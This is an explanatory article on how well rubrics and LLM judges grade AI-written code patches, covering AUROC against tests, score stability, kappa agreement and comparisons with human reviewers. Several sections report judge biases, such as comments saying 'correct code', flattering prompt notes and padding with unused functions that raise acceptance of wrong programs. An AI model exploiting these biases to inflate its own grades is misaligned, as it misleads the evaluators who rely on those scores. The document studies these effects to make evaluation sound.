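A criterion that every output meets, or that none meets, has an AUROC of 0.5. One that 99% of good patches and 97% of bad ones meet has an AUROC of 0.51.

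Criteria that both patches meet still change their scores. The tidy and working patches for the SymPy crash both met "breaks nothing" and "handles errors", which carry 5 of the 12 points. Without those two criteria, the scores fall from 0.75 and 0.67 to 0.57 and 0.43. The order stays the same, but including the two criteria raises both scores and narrows the gap between them.

*GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build video games, calculates each criterion's weight from the results as p(1 − p)², where p is the share of judgments that pass it. The weight is highest, at about 0.148, when a third of judgments pass the criterion, and zero when all or none do. The formula favours hard criteria, so a criterion with a 5% pass rate gets 0.045, compared with 0.002 for one with a 95% pass rate.

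Weighting criteria by how well they separate strong from weak outputs can undervalue important ones. If 95% of games keep the player's saved progress, the criterion "does not delete saved games" would count for almost nothing, even though the other 5% are the games one would most want to catch. These weights also change whenever the set of models does. *Trace2Eval* (2026) instead weights its eleven dimensions by how strongly experts judged each one to affect a developer's experience, which gave code execution 20% of the total. A blocker suits the saved-games criterion better than either kind of weight, because it doesn't affect scores when every game passes and still catches the rare failure.

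### Passing and failing patches in the Faros study

Gerek and colleagues at Faros AI, which sells analytics for engineering teams, ran the most thorough test of whether a rubric can distinguish passing from failing patches. They used patches that fifteen coding systems submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard between June 2024 and December 2025. The systems solved between 25.2% and 79.2% of the tasks they attempted.

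An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored each project and wrote one rubric per task on Scale AI's four axes, usually with about ten criteria. It was given the length of the developers' fix, which set the approximate number of criteria, but not the fix itself. Unlike Scale AI's rubric writer, it was told to write criteria that any correct solution could meet. GPT-5.4 then scored 7,291 patches by reading them, without access to tools or the rubric weights.

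Thirty-five tasks were solved by every system and 65 by none, so those 100 had no mix of passing and failing patches to rank. For the other 400, the team calculated an AUROC within each task and got an average of 0.826. Given one passing and one failing patch for the same issue, the rubric ranked the passing one higher about five times in six.

The rubric ordered the patches perfectly on 109 tasks but did no better than chance on 35. Its average AUROC was 0.868 for Django, a web framework that supplied 188 of the tasks, and 0.578 for Requests, a library that supplied eight. The team had tuned the rubric writer's prompt with test results from 85 of the benchmark's tasks. This doesn't seem to have inflated the score, because the AUROC was higher (0.838) on the tasks not used for tuning.

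Gerek and colleagues also scored the patches on one axis at a time, and graded the developers' own fixes:

| Axis | AUROC | Average score of the developers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| File Change | 0.773 | 0.750 |
| Spec Alignment | 0.766 | 0.819 |
| Runtime | 0.760 | 0.834 |
| Integrity | 0.583 | 0.883 |
| All four together | 0.826 | 0.814 |

The margins of error of the top three axes overlap, so their order means little. The combined score separates strong from weak outputs better than any of them does alone, partly because a longer list of criteria produces fewer ties and probably also because the axes cover different failures.

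File Change scores are weak evidence that good structure goes with working code, because the criteria largely check whether the patch edits the right files and functions, and a patch that edits the wrong function usually hasn't found the bug. The axis also favours patches that resemble the developers' fix. Among passing patches, these averaged 0.793, against 0.680 for those written differently. Across all four axes, the AUROC for the differently written patches was still 0.763, so the rubrics measure more than similarity to the developers' fix.

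Integrity separates passing from failing patches poorly because a patch can avoid collateral damage, such as weakened tests or mass renaming, without fixing anything, as an empty patch does. Integrity's AUROC of 0.583 is about what a single criterion would get if 95% of passing patches and 78% of failing ones met it. With the same 95%, a criterion would match Spec Alignment's 0.766 if about 42% of failing patches met it.

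Integrity is still useful despite the low figure. It is meant to catch damage that tests may miss, so agreement with test results is a poor measure of its value. For example, a maintainer would want to know that a working patch had renamed forty unrelated functions.

### Near misses from strong systems

The rubric separates passing from failing patches less clearly for stronger systems. Passing patches scored 0.480 higher on average than failing ones for the weakest of the fifteen systems, but only 0.062 higher for the strongest.

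Passing patches hardly explain this, since their average scores stayed between 0.766 and 0.884 for all fifteen systems. The difference came from failing patches, which were better when they came from stronger systems. Only 3.8% of the weakest system's failures passed any of the tests that the fix was supposed to turn from fail to pass, compared with 29.8% of the strongest system's. Failing patches that passed some of those tests averaged 0.719, while those that passed none averaged 0.474. A strong system's failure is often a nearly complete solution that misses one condition, so it gets a high score when the score counts the conditions met. In some cases the test itself may be wrong.

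The gap is an imperfect measure because each system submitted one patch per task, so its passing and failing patches come from different tasks, and a strong system fails mainly on the hard ones. Even so, the 0.826 probably overstates how well the rubric would do on several attempts by one strong model. The fifteen systems' patches include obvious failures from weak systems as well as near misses from strong ones, and the obvious failures are easier to rank below a working patch. A patch's score also typically shifts by about 0.11 when the agent writes a new rubric for the same task, which is more than the 0.062 difference.

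### Why Scale AI's 0.886 is not a better result

Raghavendra and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.886 for Scale AI's original rubrics, also on SWE-bench Verified. Their scores for each axis show a similar pattern, though they did not report AUROCs by axis. Failing patches lost points on File Change, Spec Alignment and Runtime but often scored well on Integrity. Passing patches earned nearly full marks on Spec Alignment and Integrity but still lost points for excessive edits.

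The difference between 0.886 and 0.826 does not show that Scale AI's rubrics discriminate better. All the patches behind the 0.886 came from Qwen3-32B, a weak model whose attempts passed about 23% of the time, and the gap was also widest for weak systems under the Faros rubrics. Scale AI's rubrics were also about twice as long, and different models wrote and applied them.

The two figures probably also measure different things. Raghavendra and colleagues describe no averaging within tasks, so their AUROC appears to pool patches from all tasks. Pooling can raise AUROC even when the scores don't separate passing from failing patches within any task. Suppose an easy task has three passing patches and one failing patch, all scored 0.9, and a hard task has one passing patch and three failing ones, all scored 0.4. The AUROC is 0.5 within each task but 0.75 across all eight patches, because most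 of the passing patches come from the task with higher scores. Someone choosing among attempts at one bug needs the within-task AUROC.

### Ranking models

Ranking models is easier than ranking patches, because a judge's errors on single tasks average out over many tasks. If a judge prefers the better model's patch on only 60% of tasks, its verdict on any one task is unreliable, but over 500 independent tasks the better model would win about 300 and would almost never end up behind.

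Gerek and colleagues ranked fifteen systems by the average rubric score of their failed patches. Tests give all those patches the same result, so the order comes from the rubric. This ranking nearly matched the ranking by share of tasks solved, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968 (1 means identical rankings). The correlation was still 0.914 on the 42 tasks that every system failed, so the match doesn't just reflect which tasks each system found hard.

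This is good evidence that a rubric can stand in for tests when comparing systems on a codebase that has none. But the systems were easy to rank because they solved anywhere from a quarter to four fifths of the tasks, so the result is little evidence that a rubric can rank two models a few points apart. And because the rubric agreed so closely with the tests, it can add little about quality when comparing whole systems. On Senior SWE-Bench, where design counts, the order of the models changed.

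Rubrics that go further beyond correctness can separate current models. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Surge AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Senior engineers wrote its 60 tasks as deliberately vague requests, such as "make this faster". Each task began with a failure by a leading model, which helps to weed out criteria that every model meets. An attempt passes only if it meets all the most serious criteria, and 54% of those concern something other than functional correctness, such as whether the agent truthfully reported what it had checked. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33.9%, and thirteen of the nineteen models passed less than 19%.

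Each criterion is tagged with one or more of eight dimensions, including engineering craft, which covers design, maintainability, reliability and security. These tags could show which dimensions separate the models, but the public leaderboard gives only one pass rate per model. It is therefore unclear whether Fable 5.2 leads on craft, honest reporting or correctness.

### Comparing code that already works

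*PreMaQ* (2026) compared four models and found that the best and worst working solutions to the same task differed substantially in maintainability measures. Neither size nor success rate identified the model that wrote the most maintainable code.

LLM judges seem to struggle to tell accepted code from code that was later revised or never accepted when both pass the automatic build. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MathlibPR*, tested them on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They collected 15,895 versions of proposed changes to Mathlib that had all passed its automatic build. Some were the versions that Mathlib accepted, and the others were later revised or never accepted. The judges filled in a rubric with eight axes, including documentation, naming and local structure, and gave an overall score.

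Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached the highest AUROC, 0.69, when it had the change, the project's style guidance and a read-only copy of the repository. Adding the results of automatic checks and the contributor's description of the change didn't help. Claude Code returned a usable review only about half the time. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored between 0.59 and 0.63 and approved most of the changes. Four smaller models did no better than about chance. When the two that gave enough usable answers compared an early version of a change with the accepted version, they picked the accepted one about half the time.

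Mathematical proofs differ from most software, the leading models have since improved, and contributors sometimes revise a version for trivial reasons. Still, when every candidate works, a rubric loses most of the signal that produces AUROCs above 0.8.

### What static analysers find across 73 models

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) measured quality with static analysers instead of a judge. The study ran Pylint, Radon and SonarQube on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

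Maintainability varied most from model to model, reliability varied moderately and security hardly at all. The result for security says more about the benchmark than about the models, since a contest program has no passwords to leak and no users to attack it. Differences in maintainability remained when the team kept only the programs that passed their tests and when it counted problems per 100 lines. These are averages per correct program on easy problems for five of the models:

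| Model | Lines of code | Complexity | Comment lines | Maintainability index | SonarQube maintainability issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 89 | 0.50 |
| o3 | 12.3 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 82 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 | 5.7 | 11.9 | 81 | 0.63 |
| Mistral Large | 11.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 74 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.8 | 6.1 | 0.02 | 65 | 0.63 |

Radon's maintainability index is a score out of 100 that combines a program's size, complexity and share of comment lines. The programs from o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are almost equally long and complex, and SonarQube found slightly fewer problems in DeepSeek-R1's. Yet o3 scores 17 points higher on the index, and the obvious difference is that DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost no comments. Some of the variation in maintainability scores therefore comes from how much the models comment, regardless of whether the comments are useful.

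Reliability has a similar problem. In correct solutions to hard problems, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B triggered about 95 Pylint warnings per 100 lines, while o3 triggered fewer than one. A rate that high suggests a single habit repeated throughout, perhaps unusual indentation, which Pylint flags on every affected line. The warnings would then reflect formatting rather than reliability.

The team also found that, across all the models, passing programs were longer, had more comments and scored higher on the maintainability index than failing ones. But on hard problems, eight of the ten models with listed averages wrote passing programs that were shorter than their programs overall. Stronger models probably write longer code and also pass more often, so pooling all the models' programs makes length look like a sign of success. When the team repeated the analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models,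 success was less strongly associated with longer code and more strongly associated with fewer warnings.

These are profiles of models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody graded the code by hand. They show that the models write code differently from one another, but Huang and colleagues say the profiles do not rank the models by quality.

### Structure, documentation and error handling on their own

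The strongest evidence on separating strong from weak outputs uses dimensions that don't match those in most code quality rubrics. None of the studies above gives a separate AUROC for structure, documentation or error handling.

There is decent evidence that models differ in how they structure code. Complexity varies widely in the study of 73 models. On SlopCodeBench, so does erosion, the share of complexity in overgrown functions. There is much less evidence that these differences identify better code, because erosion barely predicted whether the next change would work.

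Evidence on documentation is thinner, partly because researchers seldom measure it alone. Kadam groups it with structure, for example, and the Faros rubrics give it little weight. In the Mathlib study, documentation was the most common complaint when a judge declined to give a verdict. For most of the systems, it came up in at least three quarters of those cases, which is too often to help much in distinguishing one change from another.

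Readability is a poor substitute for correct behavior. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) had models restore deliberately scrambled programs. Ministral's versions often scored highest for readability among the fine-tuned models, but GPT-4.1 mini's less polished versions were far more likely to behave like the originals.

One study, *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra et al., 2026), evaluates error handling directly. It gave eleven models tasks such as connecting several business applications. Tests decided whether a solution passed, and Gemini 3 Pro separately graded its robustness (exception handling, input validation and edge cases). Kimi K2 Instruct passed 18.3% of these tasks but met 72.1% of the robustness criteria, while Grok 4 passed 36.3% and met 46.4%. The robustness grades clearly separated the two models, but in the opposite order from the tests.

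The paper chose this pair to illustrate a mismatch, so the pair doesn't show that the two measures conflict in general. The paper credits Kimi K2 Instruct with strong defensive coding and mentions its try-except blocks. But the loader that catches every error and returns empty settings also has a try-except block, and a robustness score doesn't show how many of the model's blocks were like that one.

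## How stable the scores are

A rubric score can help someone choose between two patches only if it stays the same when nothing relevant in the code changes. Random variation is the change in a score when the same judge grades the same code again. An LLM judge samples its output, so it may mark "handles errors" as met on one run and unmet on the next. Bias is a consistent shift in one direction caused by something that shouldn't matter, such as a comment claiming that the code is correct.

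Averaging over many tasks shrinks random variation but not bias. Suppose a judge's random error on a single patch is typically about 0.08. In a model's average over 100 tasks, that error falls to about 0.08/√100 = 0.008. Now suppose the judge also scores any patch with confident comments 0.03 too high, and one model always writes them. That model's average will be 0.03 too high over 100 tasks or 10,000, but any resulting lead will look more certain with 10,000.

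### Grading the same patch again

In their Faros study, Gerek and colleagues measured random variation in scores on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task they took the developers' fix and the lowest-scoring, highest-scoring and one middle-scoring submitted patch. GPT-5.4 then graded all 400 patches five times using the same rubrics. The standard deviation of a patch's five scores (roughly, their typical distance from their mean) averaged 0.020.

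That average combines 275 patches whose five scores were identical with 125 whose spread averaged about 0.064. A rubric in this study has only about ten criteria, so one changed verdict on a criterion of average weight moves the total by about 0.10. Across the study, 4.8% of verdicts changed at least once. Submitted patches that scored between 0.4 and 0.6 varied nearly three times as much as those that scored above 0.8.

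The team also had the agent write three separate rubrics for each task. The spread between a patch's scores under the three rubrics was 0.081, four times the spread from regrading. The rubrics had almost the same average length and split their weight among the four axes in almost the same way, so most of the variation came from which criteria the agent chose.

Roughly one pair of patches in fifty also switched order between two gradings with a fixed rubric, compared with roughly one in eight with a new rubric. These figures are converted from rank correlations of 0.96 and about 0.74, ignoring ties. Patches of similar quality would probably switch order more often, because this sample deliberately included the best and the worst.

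Averages over many tasks were much more stable. On the 77 tasks with both passing and failing patches, mean AUROC was 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818 under the three sets of rubrics. A company comparing two agents over a hundred tasks can therefore rely on one rubric per task, but a developer choosing between two patches for one bug has less reason to rely on a single rubric.

More reasoning did not make the judge steadier. Switching GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to medium reasoning used about ten times as many tokens and raised the average spread from 0.020 to 0.030. The average score also changed by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 patches. The experiment can't show which setting is more accurate, but scores from the two are not interchangeable.

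Raghavendra and colleagues ran a smaller test on Scale AI's original rubrics, with GPT-5 grading each criterion five times. The verdict varied on two of 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on nine of 100 written by the weaker Qwen3-32B. They conclude that stronger models write criteria that are graded more consistently. This is plausible, but the difference between two and nine is too small to be strong evidence.

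Regrading the same patch can also miss differences in how the judge scores equivalent patches. In one Django task, the issue asks for a new default value for the permissions on uploaded files. Four systems submitted patches that made only this change. Three scored 0.76 and the other scored 0.24, because the judge gave different verdicts on criteria that depend on the same line of code. Each patch was graded once, so it's unclear whether the gap was a one-off or came from some trivial difference in how the patches were written.

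### Cohen's kappa

The share of verdicts on which two graders agree can be misleading, because graders who nearly always say "met" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two judges each grade the same 100 criteria:

| | Judge B: met | Judge B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: met | 85 | 5 |
| Judge A: not met | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But each judge says "met" 90% of the time, so if they handed out verdicts at random at that rate, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges fill:

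κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two judges each marked 50 of 100 criteria "met", and they agreed on 45 that were met and 45 that weren't, they would agree 90% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa would be 0.80.

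Code from strong models meets most criteria, so the first case is the more realistic one. In the table, raw agreement is 90%, but both judges found a fault in only five of the 15 cases where at least one did.

### Agreement between judges and with people

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas for a Scale AI benchmark of 284 tasks in which agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests, or reorganise code without changing its behaviour. Software engineers wrote the rubrics, and the team dropped any criterion that at least two of three expert auditors found invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous. Judges should find the remaining criteria easier to apply than the machine-written ones in the Faros study.

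Three judges graded the same responses, for a total of 1,306 verdicts. Kappa was 0.84 between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.75 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.74 between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The team also had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers to codebase questions five times, and all five verdicts agreed on 99.2% of 510 criteria. Those were written answers, so the figure doesn't contradict the Faros study's less steady results on patches.

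Opus 4.5 agreed with itself across runs at a kappa of 0.98, well above the agreement between different judges. This suggests that judges disagree mostly because they interpret the criteria or code differently, not because of chance. Replacing the judge can therefore shift every score on a leaderboard, so the team sensibly advises anyone who reports scores to keep the judge's version fixed.

Even when 99.2% of verdicts are stable, the final result is somewhat unstable, because an answer to a codebase question passes only if it meets every criterion, and there are 10.5 criteria on average. If the unstable verdicts were spread at random, about 8% of answers (1 − 0.992^10.5) would have at least one. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, raises the same concern about its own all-or-nothing grading, so it checks whether repeated gradings by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus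 5.5 agree on the pass decision as well as on each criterion.

SWE Atlas compared its judges with human graders on 200 verdicts covering all three kinds of task. Agreement (kappa) was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, which became the benchmark's judge. The responses came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so those two judges were partly grading their own work. The result is still good evidence that a strong judge can apply carefully written criteria much as a person would.

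### Errors in checking what agents did

Judges do somewhat worse when they have a lot to read. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labelled criteria, 843 of them about coding agents. For these, the judge reads the full record of an agent's session, about 49,000 tokens on average, and decides whether the agent met one criterion. The criteria cover the requested changes, planning, tool use and the project's rules, so they are broader than code quality.

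Two groups of people independently labelled every criterion in the benchmark. They agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.81), then settled their disagreements by checking the evidence again.

The agents met 698 of the 843 coding criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, which would give that judge 50%. On the coding criteria, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 89.4%, then Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 85.0%. The two human groups averaged 90.5% against the final labels, which they had helped to set. GPT-5.4 was therefore close to human performance, but it still made a noticeable number of mistakes.

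Balanced accuracy also shows how far a judge's mistakes shrink the gaps between scores. Suppose a patch meets a share s of its criteria, and the judge is right on a share a of met criteria and a share b of unmet ones. On average it will then mark this share as met:

a × s + (1 − b) × (1 − s)

If the judge is equally accurate on two patches, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1). At a balanced accuracy of 89.4%, the multiplier is 0.788, so a true gap of 0.10 appears as about 0.08.

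The judges also made different mistakes. Some counted partial evidence as enough, and others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. On the coding criteria, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 were more lenient. The three judges' errors overlapped by only about 21% on average. If badly worded criteria were the main cause, the judges would probably have made errors on the same ones.

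### Changes that leave the code's behaviour alone

A judge that gives consistent verdicts may still be influenced by features that don't affect correctness. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* by editing programs without changing what they do. They collected 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each, and removed all the comments. They then made one change at a time and asked six models whether the program was correct.

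The table gives the share of Python programs that two of the judges accepted as correct:

| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
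| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

A comment with the words "correct code" raised GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong programs from 37% to nearly half. GPT-4o's largest drop was in Java, where comments describing the wrong task lowered its acceptance of correct programs by 26.7 percentage points. Comments affected Llama 3.1 70B more, and the "correct code" comment raised its acceptance of correct Python programs by 34.3 points.

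Most of these changes made the judges more lenient or stricter without greatly affecting their ability to tell correct code from wrong code. GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 48 points higher for correct Python programs than for wrong ones before any change, and about 43 points higher with either the "correct code" comment or the misleading comments. If every patch in a comparison carried the same comment, the ranking would probably change little. A model that habitually writes reassuring comments could distort the ranking if the others don't.

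Program length also affected the judges' verdicts. When Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions to each Python program, making the programs more than five times as long, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, and 53% of the wrong ones, up from 37%. A judge with this bias would reward unused code, which a quality rubric should penalise.

Two of the changes, the misleading comments and the random names, should affect a quality score but not a verdict on correctness. Vegetable names lowered readability scores in the experiment by Simões and Venson, but random names here generally made a judge more likely to call a program correct. The same edit could therefore lower a rubric's readability score and raise its correctness score.

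The judges were 2024 models, so the size of these shifts is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. It is unclear whether the problem shrinks as models improve. Misleading comments shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 16.1. But Peng and colleagues found that the wording of the judge's instructions had larger effects on weaker models, which suggests that some kinds of sensitivity do decline.

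### Notes in the judge's prompt

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed the judge's prompt while keeping the code the same. They asked the judge to pick the better answer, without a rubric, in 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks, each with one right and one wrong answer. They then added a short note about each answer that distinguished the two in ways unrelated to the code. For example, one prompt described the first answer as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant.

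The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, on tasks that ask for new code are the most extreme:

| Note on the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer is right | Accuracy when the second answer is right | Same verdict on two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 58.6% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 68.2% |
| Refined for clarity and correctness | 86.9% | 16.8% | 77.4% |
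| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 86.1% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 65.9% |

With the note about tone, the judge picked the first answer more than 90% of the time, whether or not it was right. It gave the same verdict twice in 86% of cases, up from 59%, but its accuracy, averaged over the two positions, was about 50%, no better than chance. A high rate of repeated verdicts can therefore come from a bias toward one position rather than from the quality of the code.

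That model was barely better than chance without notes, so it wasn't a usable judge. Zhao and colleagues also tested a much stronger GPT model, which picked the right answer 77% to 83% of the time without notes. In the test-writing tasks, a note that the first answer contained "rich formatting and engaging trivia" cut its accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%, while its consistency rose from 69.9% to 81.6%. To save money, the team ran this model only with the right answer listed first, so we can't tell from the results how often a flattering note would have led it to pick a wrong answer.

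A note saying that someone has revised an answer for correctness would be useful evidence if it were true, and nothing indicated that the notes were invented. But evaluators might well leave a model's name in a prompt, and names affected the GPT judge too. When a note credited the right answer to the "well-known model" AlphaCode2, the judge's accuracy rose by 3 points on code repair and fell by 15 on test writing. Evaluators can easily avoid this effect by hiding the names of the models being graded.

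### What a small difference in scores means

Scores from a single rubric move in steps. If ten criteria have a total weight of 20, two patches with different scores must differ by at least 0.05, and a gap of 0.05 or 0.10 usually comes from one or two verdicts. Anyone choosing between the patches will learn more from checking those verdicts against the code, which takes a few minutes, than from comparing the totals.

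Scores from different rubrics must differ by much more than scores from the same rubric to establish that one patch is better. Switching to a new rubric typically changes a patch's score by about 0.11, so a patch that scores 0.85 on one rubric isn't demonstrably better than a patch that scores 0.78 on another.

For whole models, the random part becomes small if there are enough tasks. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a rubric-to-rubric spread of 0.081 adds an error of about 0.011 to an average over 50 tasks and about 0.004 over 500. But the choice of tasks and the agent's inconsistency add to the uncertainty. On SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of its attempts and Opus 4.7 passed 41.9%, each with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. The 1.6-point gap is well within those margins, so the benchmark doesn't show which model is better. The margins are probably too narrow, because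 they treat three attempts at the same task as independent and leave out any error by the judge.

### Safeguards with measured effects

Peng and colleagues tested several ways to make judges more accurate, using six models and a fifth of their benchmark. Taking a majority vote over repeated gradings helped, particularly on the coding criteria, and three to five votes gave most of the benefit. In the Faros study, grading a patch once cost about half a cent, so grading it five times would cost under three cents. Voting reduces random errors, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

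Every model was also less accurate when a single call covered four or five coding criteria instead of one, often by ten points or more. Pathak and colleagues found the opposite on their Java exam, but the answers were short and the models were older. Separate calls are probably worth the money when the judge has to search through a long record, though the gain is likely to be smaller for a seven-line patch.

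Telling the judge to be strict does not reliably make it more accurate. On the coding criteria, a strict prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points but lowered that of the stronger Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 points. A prompt therefore has to be tested with the judge that will use it.

Moon and colleagues tried to reduce bias by having Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging a Python program. The average shift from the six superficial changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct ones. But the judge's accuracy on the unedited programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Running tests, where possible, avoids the bias because a comment can't change what a program returns.

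Judges that compare two answers side by side can favor one position. Without any notes, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was 17 points more accurate on new code when the right answer came first, while Qwen3-4B was 8 points more accurate when it came second. Grading each pair in both orders reveals this bias, and averaging the two results largely cancels it. Scoring one patch at a time against a rubric avoids order bias, although comments and length can still bias the score.

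Evaluators can test whether their own judge and rubric reward comments that merely claim the code is correct. They can take twenty patches, add a comment such as "tested and correct" to a copy of each, and grade both versions several times against the same rubric. If the average score rises by more than regrading alone would explain, the judge is giving credit for the comment.

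## Whether scores match what human reviewers decide

A judge can give the same code the same score every time, but its scores can still differ from what people think of the code. Researchers therefore compare its verdicts with three kinds of human judgment: ratings on a scale, choices between two versions of the code, and maintainers' decisions about whether to merge a change.

A judge can match a reviewer's ratings and preferences exactly and still be wrong about what she would merge. Suppose she sees two working patches for the SymPy crash. She rates one 4 and the other 3, so she prefers the first, but she merges neither because the project requires a test with every bug fix and neither patch includes one.

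### Ratings on a scale

*Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with human ratings on three tasks: translating code between programming languages, writing a function from a description, and summarising code in plain language. Twelve models produced 450 responses, and two people gave each one an overall score from 1 to 5. The table gives correlations with the average of the two scores, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column is for older metrics that measure how much text an answer shares with a reference answer.

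| Task | One human rater with the other | Best LLM judge with the human average | Best text-overlap measure with the human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Writing functions | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Summaries | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

Wang and colleagues call the judges' results on the first two tasks near-human, which is a little generous because the average of two people's scores varies less than one person's. The judges failed on summaries. In one case, GPT-4o gave 5 out of 5 to a summary that described a method step by step, while the two people gave it an average of 2.75. An ideal summary would have been one sentence. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier.

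The team also asked judges to pick the better of two responses or declare a tie. The best method, which used GPT-4o, was right on 65% of translation pairs, against 33% for guessing. The paper concludes that such choices are also very inconsistent, because this method gave the same result for only 21% of pairs when the team reversed the order. That doesn't fit the 65% accuracy. A judge whose choice changes with the order is right in at most one of the two orders, so with 21% consistency it could be right on at most 21 + 79/2, or about 61%, of pairs. The 21% is probably the share of pairs where the judge chose the same position both times, in which case a low figure is a good sign.

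LLM judges do well on narrow yes-or-no questions, as Raghavendra and colleagues found on SWE Atlas. *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, reports a kappa of 0.71 between an LLM reviewer and the majority vote of expert annotators on whether a submission broke an explicit rule.

People agree less on some qualities than on others. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts rated answers to questions about codebases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that works for scales), was 0.84 on correctness and 0.32 on clarity. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports 0.69 to 0.81 for whether a summary covers the right content and 0.57 to 0.58 for conciseness. Part of the difference may be statistical, since alpha is low when nearly all answers are equally clear, even if the raters differ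 by only a point.

*Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) found good agreement on readability among developers with similar professional backgrounds. A rubric written for one team may therefore have more consistent human judgments to match than one written for all developers.

### Agreement that comes from the rubric

Human reviewers can agree much more when they share a rubric. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google in which three of the paper's authors judged whether 52 patches for five bugs were valid. Every patch had passed the test that reproduced its bug. Each rater wrote a rubric after reading the bug report and the developers' fix. When the three used their own rubrics, their kappa was 0.31. When two of them used the same rubric, it rose to between 0.53 and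 0.84.

When the raters judged the same patches again using someone else's rubric, the kappa between each rater's new and earlier verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. The clearest case was Rater 2, whose verdicts under Rater 1's rubric had a kappa of 0.84 with Rater 1's verdicts but 0.36 with Rater 2's own earlier ones.

A rubric can make raters agree by settling a question they would otherwise have answered differently, but its answer may be wrong. One sample rubric from the study concerns a variable that the program never sets. It requires the fix to give the variable a value on the line that declares it. Setting the same value in every constructor (the code that runs when a program creates an object) would normally fix the bug too, but raters who followed the rubric would all reject that patch. They would be right only if the project had a good reason for the rule.

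Shi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write rubrics for 50 bugs. Developers edited 44 of the rubrics, mostly by deleting unnecessary requirements. When Gemini judged 115 patches with the edited rubrics, it agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.38 with the unedited ones. It accepted 93% of the patches that people considered valid, but people had rejected 35% of the patches it accepted. The human raters had initially disagreed about most of that 35%.

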